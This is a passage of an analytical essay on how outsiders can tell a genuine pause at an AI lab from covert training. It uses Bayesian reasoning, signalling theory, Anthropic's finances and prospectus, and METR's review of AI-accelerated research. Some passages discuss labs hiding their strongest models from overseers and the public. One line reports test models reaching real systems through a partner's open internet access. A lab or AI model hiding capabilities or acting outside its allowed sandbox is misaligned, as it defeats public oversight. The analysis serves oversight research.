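Comparing labs can also help identify the cause of a silence. A worldwide chip shortage or a new law would probably slow several labs at once, whereas a failed training run would slow only one. But the comparison doesn't help distinguish a pause from secret work, since either could explain why a single lab went silent.

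### Ordinary and less ordinary reasons for a gap

The most common reason for a gap is that the lab is preparing its next model. OpenAI spent six months (about 180 days) on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. That is much longer than the 112 days in the example, and OpenAI was neither pausing nor hiding an abandoned project. GPT-4 is only weak evidence about today's schedules, since OpenAI now releases a main model about every eight weeks. But preparation still takes time. According to Znews, nearly 200 partners tested GPT-5.5 before its release.

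The lab may also be training for longer than usual. Developers can often improve an existing model with a few more weeks of reinforcement learning, but a new and larger model has to go through pretraining first. A lab that switched from frequent small updates to one large model would leave a long gap in its release record, and an observer could mistake that gap for a slowdown even if the lab's work had sped up.

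Some training runs produce a model that is no better than its predecessor, or too little better to justify its cost, as Meta found with Behemoth. Labs have little reason to publicise a disappointing result, so outsiders often learn about one from anonymous employees or not at all. A failed run can look much like a pause from outside, because in both cases the lab has stopped improving its strongest model and has nothing new to sell.

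A shortage of chips can delay the release of a finished model, since every chip a lab uses to serve customers is unavailable for research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, and this trade-off came up in ten of them. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A lab that agreed would have a reason to delay a release whenever chips were scarce. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether it lacked the chips to serve a new model or preferred to use them for research.

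A government or a court could also stop a release. The law Amodei proposed in November would let regulators block models that failed safety tests, so legal holds may become more common. Observers could allow for a general law because it would be public, but a private request from a security agency would be much harder to spot. Officials might instead intervene to stop companies from keeping powerful research systems to themselves, a possibility raised in seven of the interviews by Field and colleagues.

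The two remaining explanations, a real pause and covert work, matter most to rivals. The interviews suggest that many researchers find covert work, or something close to it, plausible. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Field and colleagues also sorted the 20 clearest answers, and only half of those participants expected labs to keep models that can speed up AI research for internal use. A fifth expected labs to release them, and the rest gave mixed answers.

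These numbers are a poor guide to how often labs work in secret. Only 25 of the 182 researchers whom Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the releases in the table. Keeping a model internal is also covert only if the lab hides the work, and Anthropic told the public about Mythos while holding it back.

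### How silence changes the odds

Bayes' rule is a standard way to update beliefs about what explains a silence. For each explanation, the observer needs a prior, which is how probable the explanation seemed beforehand, and a likelihood, which is how probable the silence would be if the explanation were true. Multiplying the two gives each explanation a score. Dividing that score by the sum of all the scores gives the posterior, which is how probable the explanation is given the silence.

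The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works. "Preparation" includes longer training runs, and "failure" includes chip shortages and legal holds.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the silence | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 70% | 0.1 | 0.07 | 23% |
| Pause | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 29% |
| Covert work | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 29% |
| Failure | 10% | 0.6 | 0.06 | 19% |
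| Total | 100% | | 0.31 | 100% |

The probability that the lab is just preparing its next model falls from 70% to 23%, because a gap this long would be unusual if nothing had changed. The probabilities of a pause and of covert work each rise from 10% to 29%. An observer who started with these estimates should now think that something other than preparation is probably going on.

The odds between a pause and covert work, however, do not move. They were one to one before the silence and they are one to one after it. The reason is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. The rule for any pair of explanations is

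odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The silence is nine times as likely under a pause as under preparation (0.9 versus 0.1), so the odds of a pause against preparation rise from 1:7 to 9:7. It is equally likely under a pause and under covert work (0.9 for each), so the odds between those two don't change. The silence is therefore good evidence that something changed at the lab, but it doesn't help distinguish a pause from covert work.

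The 0.1 for preparation is close to the 0.14 that random timing gives. If OpenAI's releases were as regular as the eight-model table suggests, it should be nearer 0.007. Preparation would then fall to 2%, while pause and covert work would each rise to 37% and failure to 24%. Better data on release dates could therefore make an observer much surer that the gap was abnormal, but a pause and covert work would still be equally likely.

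Under this rule, one silence can also deepen a disagreement. Suppose a trusting observer starts with 16% for a pause and 4% for covert work, while a suspicious one starts with 4% and 16%, and both accept all the other numbers in the table. After the silence, the trusting observer puts a pause at 46% and covert work at 12%, while the suspicious observer puts a pause at 12% and covert work at 46%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and each now has more reason to feel confirmed. Two rival governments could end up in this position if a lab in one of their countries went silent.

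The likelihoods depend on what the lab says it has stopped. The 0.9 for a pause assumes the lab has stopped releasing models as well as training them. A lab that has paused only training still has finished models to sell, so the chance of a long silence might be no higher than during ordinary preparation, about 0.1. With that figure, the posterior for a pause drops to 4% and the posterior for covert work rises to 39%. An observer should therefore be suspicious of a silence that the announced restraint would not produce, although a failed run could also explain it.

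The 0.9 for covert work is just as open to question. A lab that wanted to hide its progress might keep selling older models and release small updates to make its schedule look normal. In that case covert work would be less likely than a pause to produce a silence, and the silence would favour a pause. Whether a lab working covertly would go silent or keep releasing depends partly on what it would gain from secrecy and what it would lose by going silent. To tell the two explanations apart, an observer needs evidence that one of them would produce much more often than the other.

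### Steady releases can mislead too

Regular releases also don't prove that a lab is showing the public its best work, because it can release smaller models while keeping its strongest one internal. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate a larger one. A participant interviewed by Field and colleagues expected labs to train a large model, withhold it and sell only the distilled versions. Selling the large model would be uneconomical and would let competitors distill it themselves.

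OpenAI's autumn releases show that a release schedule can be a poor guide to what is happening in the lab. The company paused training of its most capable models after an incident on 20 September. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out two days later. GPT-6.1 Sol followed on 29 September, just after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6.1 Terra came out on 26 October. An observer who counted releases would have seen four new models in five weeks and concluded that OpenAI was speeding up.

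OpenAI trained the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna with methods similar to those it used for GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. The differences in ability can be small. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, according to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). A lab can thus keep its customers reasonably happy for a while without releasing anything that extends the frontier.

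The gap between flagships did not reveal OpenAI's restraint either. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training, yet only 75 days passed between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 77 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 during an ordinary summer.

Part of the explanation is that labs develop several models at once. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's share-offering prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier. When one model slips, another may be almost ready to take its place. This overlap makes a lab's schedule more regular but a worse indicator of trouble with any single model.

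A lab's strongest model may be missing from the public record even on the day the lab launches a flagship. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that five days later OpenAI disclosed that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. That model must have existed, at least in some form, when Astra launched.

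Mills reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, but they were anonymous, and many wanted the companies to be more careful, which could bias how they describe the models. Some public evidence supports them. One of Anthropic's mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, that relied on a research version of Claude customers could not buy.

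AI companies have withheld their best model while releasing others before. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model, during the six months it spent preparing GPT-4. Although OpenAI's staff already had GPT-4, millions of people who tried ChatGPT in the winter of 2022 took it for the state of the art.

Bayes' rule applies to continued releases as well as to silence. If a lab would be equally likely to keep releasing cheaper models whether it was training normally, had paused training or was hiding a stronger model, then those releases should not change the odds among the three.

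An observer can learn more by counting only releases that beat the lab's own previous best. By this count, OpenAI has advanced once since 3 September 2026, with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it reports scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. The other autumn models are excluded, so the four releases in five weeks no longer look like a burst of progress. This count is harder to keep, because labs choose which benchmarks to publish and a model can be better at coding but worse at something else. It also misses models that customers cannot buy, such as the one OpenAI disclosed on 8 September.

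## Third step: work out what silence costs the company

A lab that withholds its best models loses sales. A lab working in secret would lose the same sales, so the loss doesn't prove that the lab means what it says. A sacrifice is evidence of honesty only if it would cost a lab with something to hide more than it would cost an honest lab.

### Which sacrifices show intent

Michael Spence set out the principle in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model can see a job applicant's education but not their productivity. Spence assumed that education doesn't raise productivity but is easier for productive people to get. In his simplest example, an unproductive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a productive worker is worth 2. Reaching an education level y costs the unproductive worker y and the productive worker y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a set level and 1 to everyone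 else.

Studying therefore raises a worker's pay by 1. If the set level is 1.5, studying costs an unproductive worker 1.5 and a productive worker 0.75, so only the productive worker enrols. Any level between 1 and 2 sorts the two groups, so employers can tell from a diploma who is productive even though nobody learned anything useful. If education cost both groups the same, employers would learn nothing from a diploma.

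For a lab that goes dark, the comparison involves five quantities:

- L, the sales it loses by withholding products
- V, the value of the research progress it would otherwise make
- B, what it gains if outsiders believe it has paused, for example because rivals slow down too
- S, the value it places on slowing down for its own sake, which is zero for an insincere lab
- G, what it gains by keeping a model to itself while research continues, since chips that served customers can run experiments and rivals can't copy the model

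The table uses invented numbers: L = 4, V = 9, B = 10, G = 1, and S = 12 for a sincere lab.

| What the lab does | Payoff compared with business as usual | Sincere lab | Insincere lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps selling and researching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes dark and pauses research | B + S − L − V | 9 | −3 |
| Goes dark and researches in secret | B + G − L | 7 | 7 |

The paused lab loses its sales and its progress by going dark, a total of 13. The covert lab loses only its sales and gets a little back, for a net loss of 3. This is the reverse of Spence's condition, because the insincere lab loses less. The insincere lab does best by working in secret and the sincere lab by pausing. Outsiders see the same silence from both, so withholding products can't signal restraint by itself.

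Giving up research capacity can help distinguish a real pause from a pretended one. Suppose a lab hands over a share f of its research chips and staff in a way that outsiders can check, perhaps by leasing the chips to another company. A lab that has really paused loses almost nothing more, because it wasn't using them to make stronger models. A covert lab loses about f × V, so its payoff falls to B + G − L − fV. With these numbers, that is 7 − 9f, which is negative once f exceeds 78%. An insincere lab would then rather carry on as usual than pretend to pause. If the lab hands over only 20%, the payoff from pretending is still 5.2.

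The size of the sacrifice therefore matters a lot, and Anthropic's looks modest. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. The dozens of technical staff it had already moved to safety and security work, and the 100 or more it is moving now, are only a few percent of that total, though probably a larger share of its researchers. Staff may also be mattering less to a lab's progress. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. If AI does more of the research, a lab can give up people and keep most of V, so an observer should give more weight to chips.

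Some expensive safety measures don't distinguish between the two kinds of lab. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. These measures make theft harder, which is a good reason to adopt them, but a covert lab would want them at least as much because they would also help it keep its work secret.

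The training delay differs because it doesn't affect L. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's current products remain available. If the delay is real, it slows the company's research. If Anthropic were secretly training anyway, announcing a delay would harm it only if someone found out.

### What a refusal to disclose means

A lab that has really paused could also open its records. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 why outsiders might treat a refusal as bad news. Suppose every lab has records showing how far it has held back, on a scale from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. Labs can hide their records but can't forge them.

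If outsiders assumed that silent labs scored 50 on average, every lab above 50 would benefit from disclosing. The labs still silent would then score between 0 and 50, and outsiders would lower their estimate to 25. Every lab above 25 would disclose next, and this would continue until only the worst lab had no reason to disclose. Outsiders could then safely assume the worst about any lab that stayed silent.

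This argument requires that everyone knows the lab has something to disclose. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examined what happens when some of those who stay silent have nothing to show. Let q be the chance that a lab has no usable records. Labs with good records still disclose, but labs with bad ones can now hide among the labs that have none. With the same scale, the score below which labs stay silent is

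100 × √q / (1 + √q)

If q is 25%, outsiders should estimate a silent lab's score at 33, because it may be an average lab with no records or a bad one with something to hide. If q falls to 4%, the estimate drops to 17. If q is zero, the original argument holds again, and outsiders should assume a silent lab has the worst possible score.

Outsiders rarely know whether a quiet AI lab has a finished model to announce, or records that an assessor could verify. That uncertainty can help a lab working in secret avoid suspicion. Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that disclosure does the discloser no harm, but training records contain research secrets that a sincere lab may have good reason to protect. A sincere lab could therefore have redacted METR's findings as heavily as Anthropic did.

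A lab can lower q by making it public that the evidence exists. If the public knew that an embedded evaluator had seen a lab's training logs, the lab would have a harder time explaining why the evaluator could not describe them. Dependence on investors has a similar effect, because listed American companies must publish their results every quarter, and people notice when one doesn't.

### How long could Anthropic afford to stay dark?

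A company that depends on sales can't go without them forever. Its runway is how long its money would last if its income fell. Outsiders can estimate Anthropic's runway because the company had to publish its accounts before listing its shares. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so outsiders have no comparable accounts for it.

In normal times Anthropic's sales roughly cover its costs. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, while an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, according to the amended filing of 2 November (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Much of the loss came from $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, and another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for the company's donation programme (CNN Chile 2026, *Anthropic suma ingresos por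 US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*). Anthropic's net loss over nine months was much larger, about $104 billion, but it is a poor guide to how long the company's cash will last, because most of it reflects an increase in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares.

On 30 September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, or $131.9 billion in total. It had raised $141 billion since its founding, so it still had most of its investors' money. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, made the same point in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

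Spending is harder to project. Third-quarter operating costs were about $17.5 billion. Without the donation charge, they were about $15.5 billion, or $5.2 billion a month. About $9.9 billion of that quarterly total went on computing. The computing figure is CNN Chile's nine-month total minus the $8.95 billion that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports for the first half of the year. Everything else, excluding the donation, cost roughly $1.9 billion a month.

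But the computing bill is set to rise. Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for chips and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September, or $5.8 billion a month. About $378 billion more is due by the end of 2030, an average of $9.7 billion a month. With the other costs, total spending is $7.7 billion a month in the first year and $11.6 billion a month after that.

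The table gives the runway under four assumptions. The last column adds the $81 billion share offering of November.

| Assumption | Months from September funds | Months with the share offering |
|---|---|---|
| All sales stop, spending stays at the third-quarter rate | 25 | 41 |
| All sales stop, contracts fall due | 15 | 22 |
| Releases stop, revenue falls by four-fifths over six months, contracts fall due | 18 | 26 |
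| Releases stop, revenue holds steady, contracts fall due | 30 | 44 |

The first two rows describe a lab that withdraws from the market entirely, which no large lab has done. The last two describe a lab that releases nothing new but still sells its existing models.

The assumption in the third row comes from Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue. After six months without a release, Anthropic would have no models that new. If it kept only the business its older models attract now, its revenue would fall by at least 80%. That is too pessimistic, because many customers who now switch to the company's newer models would stay with the older ones if there were nothing newer.

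PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, offers another reason to expect this. Its analysts estimate that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, but they expect the difficulty of switching suppliers to last longer. Companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test and approve software, and replacing it takes more work than choosing a different model. Anthropic's revenue during a silence would probably fall somewhere between the third and fourth rows.

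The runway figures are rough in other ways too. The share offering may have brought Anthropic less than $81 billion, because existing shareholders also sold stock and the company receives nothing from those sales. On the other hand, Anthropic could cut its spending, and a lab short of money would cancel whatever contracts it could. Yeni Şafak put Anthropic's commitments at $417 billion when the company first filed, and reported that the total could nearly double if cancellable or planned contracts were included.

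Even the shortest estimate is more than a year. The 112-day silence considered earlier would cost Anthropic about $21 billion if it sold nothing, or 16% of the money it had in September. Anthropic depends on sales, so it would struggle to stay dark for several years, but it could pay for four months of secret work. That may be all the time a lab needs if AI speeds up research enough.

### Rivals, customers and shareholders

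Cash reserves don't protect a lab from its competitors, and each month of silence is likely to hurt it more than the last. Open models, which anyone can download, trail the best commercial ones by only about four months, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI cited by Yeni Şafak. A lab that released nothing for 112 days would therefore face free models nearly as good as its own. The Chinese company Moonshot already sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

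Prices are also falling across the industry. According to data from the financial research firm Morningstar, the price of AI text processing fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, an average of about 15% a month. Some of that may reflect customers moving to cheaper models, but Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, two months after OpenAI made a larger cut. A lab with nothing new to sell would have to keep cutting the price of an ageing model or lose customers.

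Competitive pressure is also a reason to doubt that a lab would pause alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories acknowledged no lab could slow down by itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party does better for itself by refusing. B is largest for a lab when its rivals respond to a pause by pausing too. That makes a real pause more attractive but also raises the reward for faking one.

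Holding back only the best model costs a company much less. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding Mythos from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. But revenue more than doubled while Mythos was still off the market, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale, but withholding it caused no visible drop. An observer looking only for falling sales would have missed that Anthropic was holding something back.

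Customers would find a complete silence harder to overlook. More than 11,900 organisations each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September, and about 250 brought at least $10 million. Many pay by usage, so they can cut their spending within days of finding something better. They would also ask Anthropic's sales staff when the next model was coming, and some would repeat the answer.

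Shareholders would notice too, but they have little power to make Anthropic change course. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and is held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally appoints the majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

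These arrangements make a sincere and costly pause more believable, because investors can't easily overrule it. They would also protect the founders if they wanted to continue research in secret at the expense of sales. Unhappy investors could still sell their shares, which would matter most when Anthropic next needed to raise money.

### Companies that can pay for silence

Google has less to lose from a gap between models. Anthropic told investors that it gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI tools, whereas Google also has advertising and cloud computing. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected labs inside larger technology companies to have more freedom to keep models internal. If Google stopped releasing Gemini models for a year, it could keep funding the research from other income, so an observer would learn very little from a runway calculation like Anthropic's.

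Still, even Google and Meta need outside money for AI on this scale. Both are seeking new funding for data centres, and Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). The investors they approach will want to know what the data centres are for. Google could keep quiet about a model for longer than Anthropic, but it would have more trouble explaining why it was spending tens of billions of dollars on AI with no visible results.

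Safe Superintelligence, which has said it will build only one product, is a clearer exception. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 and reportedly another $2 billion in April 2025, at a $32 billion valuation, without selling anything. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change, partly because he saw value in letting the world experience powerful AI along the way.

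The case shows that a famous founder can fund a silent lab without customers. But $3 billion would cover only about 17 days of Anthropic's spending at its third-quarter rate. A small lab can run on investors' money for years, but training and serving the largest models takes much more, and the labs doing that have so far depended on sales, a rich parent company or both.

### What Anthropic told its investors

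Investors can also sue, and in this respect a prospectus differs from a blog post. Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay first in its prospectus. In the 26 October filing, which Tech Trenches quotes, it told investors that it had "recently" postponed pretraining of a new model by "more than a month" to protect its weights better against theft. It listed the delay among the risks to the business and warned that its safety measures might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster.

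EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that the company warned these measures could affect its revenue growth and results. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) says the risk section runs about 94 pages. It also says four models reached real computer systems during safety tests because a testing partner had left their internet access on.

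The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that for years talking about the dangers of AI cost Anthropic little and helped it stand out as the careful lab. Statements in a prospectus are riskier because the company can be liable to investors for them. In Spence's terms, this liability is the right kind of cost for a credible signal, because a company that describes a real delay runs little risk, while one that invents a delay risks lawsuits and being contradicted by any employee who knows the truth.

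This protection has three weaknesses. First, nobody in government vouched for the claim. The cover of the filing carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate, so any penalty would come after somebody had discovered a falsehood.

The second problem is that the statement is vague. "Recently" and "more than a month" could fit many schedules, and Anthropic gave neither a planned start date nor a new one. It could easily defend the statement legally as long as it had postponed something.

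The third is that securities law protects investors, and secret research might make investors richer. Suppose Anthropic had told shareholders that it was delaying a training run and then carried it out anyway. If the model succeeded, few shareholders would sue over a deception that raised the value of their stock, although people who had sold too early might. Rivals and the public would also have been misled about the pace of AI development, but they usually have no claim under these laws. Liability would deter a false pause much more strongly if the secret work went wrong.

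The prospectus is also evidence of how much Anthropic stands to lose from a real pause. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and notes its warning that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. On his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would not pace the frontier on its own, apart from letting in embedded evaluators. If research progress is that important to the company, giving up some of it is a real sacrifice, but the company also has a strong reason to only pretend to pause.

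### Why the share price is hard to read

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, WPXI reports. The company had sold them for $83 less than two weeks earlier. The shares might have fallen on news of the delay if investors had believed it would cost Anthropic a lot.

At least one possible explanation for the rise is unrelated to the delay. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, a company that compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's closing price. Funds that track an index must buy the shares it includes. The stock was up about 7% in the morning, so more than half of the day's rise came later. That fits a rush of buying before the close, but good news could also have spread during the day.

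Anyone who had read the prospectus already knew that Anthropic had postponed pretraining for more than a month, so the price on 29 November should have reflected the delay. Investors learned from the essay that the delay would last at least six weeks, and that Anthropic was moving more staff and proposing new laws. Some investors may have liked the proposals, since a rule that slowed every leading lab would cost Anthropic less than slowing alone.

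Tech Trenches admits that it can't say how much of the rise was due to the essay, but still concludes that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost". That conclusion is too strong, because investors may have seen a cost that index buying and other news outweighed. The price rise counts against a claim that the delay was a severe financial blow, but it doesn't show whether investors thought the delay was cheap, thought it was worth the cost, or doubted it was real.

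### Why secrecy is worth more when AI does the research

A lab can profit from working in secret even if nobody believes it has paused. Its payoff in the table is B + G − L, which is positive with B at zero if G is larger than L. When models gave researchers only a little help, G was small, and a lab that stopped selling would have lost money. As models speed up research, the chips that serve customers become more valuable for research, and selling a model gives rivals a better research tool. With the invented numbers, going dark becomes profitable with B at zero when G rises from 1 to more than 4.

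Anthropic warned investors that its growing use of AI in its own research might make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety work. The warning also describes a rising G, though nobody outside the labs can measure how much it has risen.

The best evidence of what researchers expect comes from the interviews by Field and colleagues, in which half of the 20 clear answers favoured secrecy and a fifth favoured public release. The reasons that participants gave match the terms of the payoff comparison fairly well:

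| Reason | Interviews | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model would help competitors | 12 | Secrecy (G) |
| Chips are worth more in research than in serving customers | 10 | Secrecy (G) |
| Others could copy or misuse the model | 6 | Secrecy (G and S) |
| Labs need revenue and investors | 10 | Release (L) |
| Governments would intervene | 7 | Release |
| Some companies have an open culture or depend on sales | 6 | Release (L) |
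| Customers in other fields can create more value with the model | 4 | Release (L) |
| Secrets leak anyway | 3 | Release |

The counts show how often each reason came up, but nobody checked whether a second person would have sorted the interviews the same way. The first author worked out the categories alone, and Claude, an AI system, helped sort participants' overall positions.

In the 2025 interviews, one startup founder thought that people overestimated the chance of secrecy because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. That argument is now weaker for Anthropic, which has more than six times that sum in hand, even before the proceeds of its share offering. It could keep a model to itself for a year without raising more money.

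However, Anthropic also has far more to lose. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times that of a year earlier, and it has signed contracts on the assumption that the growth will continue. L and G have both risen, and the public figures don't show which has risen faster.

A lab doesn't have to choose between them, though, if it sells distilled models and keeps the full ones for research. That would preserve most of L while capturing much of G, and it would give customers and investors little reason to complain. Releases would continue, so outsiders' only clue would be the gap between the models the lab sells and the ones it uses itself.

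## Fourth step: estimate how far unreleased models are ahead

A lab's internal lead is the gap between the best model its own staff can use and the best one it sells. An observer can express it as a delay (how long the lab has a model before releasing it) or as a difference in ability. A lab that improves its models twice as fast gains twice as much ability during the same four-month delay, so an estimate of the lead needs both the length of the delay and the speed of progress.

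A few past cases show how long labs have held models back. The best evidence on speed comes from METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI. thezvi reproduces METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and figures for training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, but the most sensitive topics were off limits, and Anthropic declined a few of its data requests.

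The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is sensibly wider than the confidence interval, which allows for scatter in the scores but not for the chance that the index measures the wrong thing. AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make the past year's progress look faster by comparison. The estimate could also be too low if AI is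 taking over more research tasks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this guess very uncertain. If that share applies to the extra speed, then AI contributes 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

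Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and one researcher's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount, since experiments still take time to run.

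### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report that was not already public, but METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut heavily, including from the analysis of what might slow future progress. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

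That reason is plausible, but METR wrote that the public now has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The missing pages might not settle much either, since researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the redacted evidence. thezvi reads the report as implying that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR's stated confidence already reflects the redacted evidence, so readers who can't see that evidence would count it twice if they also treated it as a separate, unpublished argument.

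### What the unreleased models changed

Anthropic had already published lower estimates of the speed-up, 1.5 or more in the September system card for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5. METR explained that its estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet launched.

A rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small next to an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models had more effect on the shape of the trend. With public models alone, as thezvi notes, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models scored too high for that to hold. But *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of comments on LessWrong, redraws METR's graph several ways and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well. On that reading, Anthropic did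 speed up, but by less than the headline figure.

A more serious objection is that the speed-up may have a different cause. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024. This happened when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores changed pace only in late 2025, and the change is visible in public models. Perhaps Anthropic got the same gain from the same technique a year later.

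METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025. It disagrees about the present, but most of its reasons are redacted. A one-time gain from a new training method should leave progress faster but steady, while a gain from AI doing more of the research could keep growing. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, which favours its view, but gives too little detail for outsiders to judge how strong those signs are.

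Outsiders who relied on Anthropic's risk reports would have been misled in either case. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR examined the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It concluded that the public version of the report "overall understates" the acceleration.

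Anthropic's safety policy has a further threshold, for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company meets it when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. She works at METR but based this view on published material, since she did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her view depends on treating benchmark progress as overall progress, the step METR was most careful about.

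Well-informed forecasters also underestimated the acceleration. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Which of the unreleased models has Anthropic shipped?

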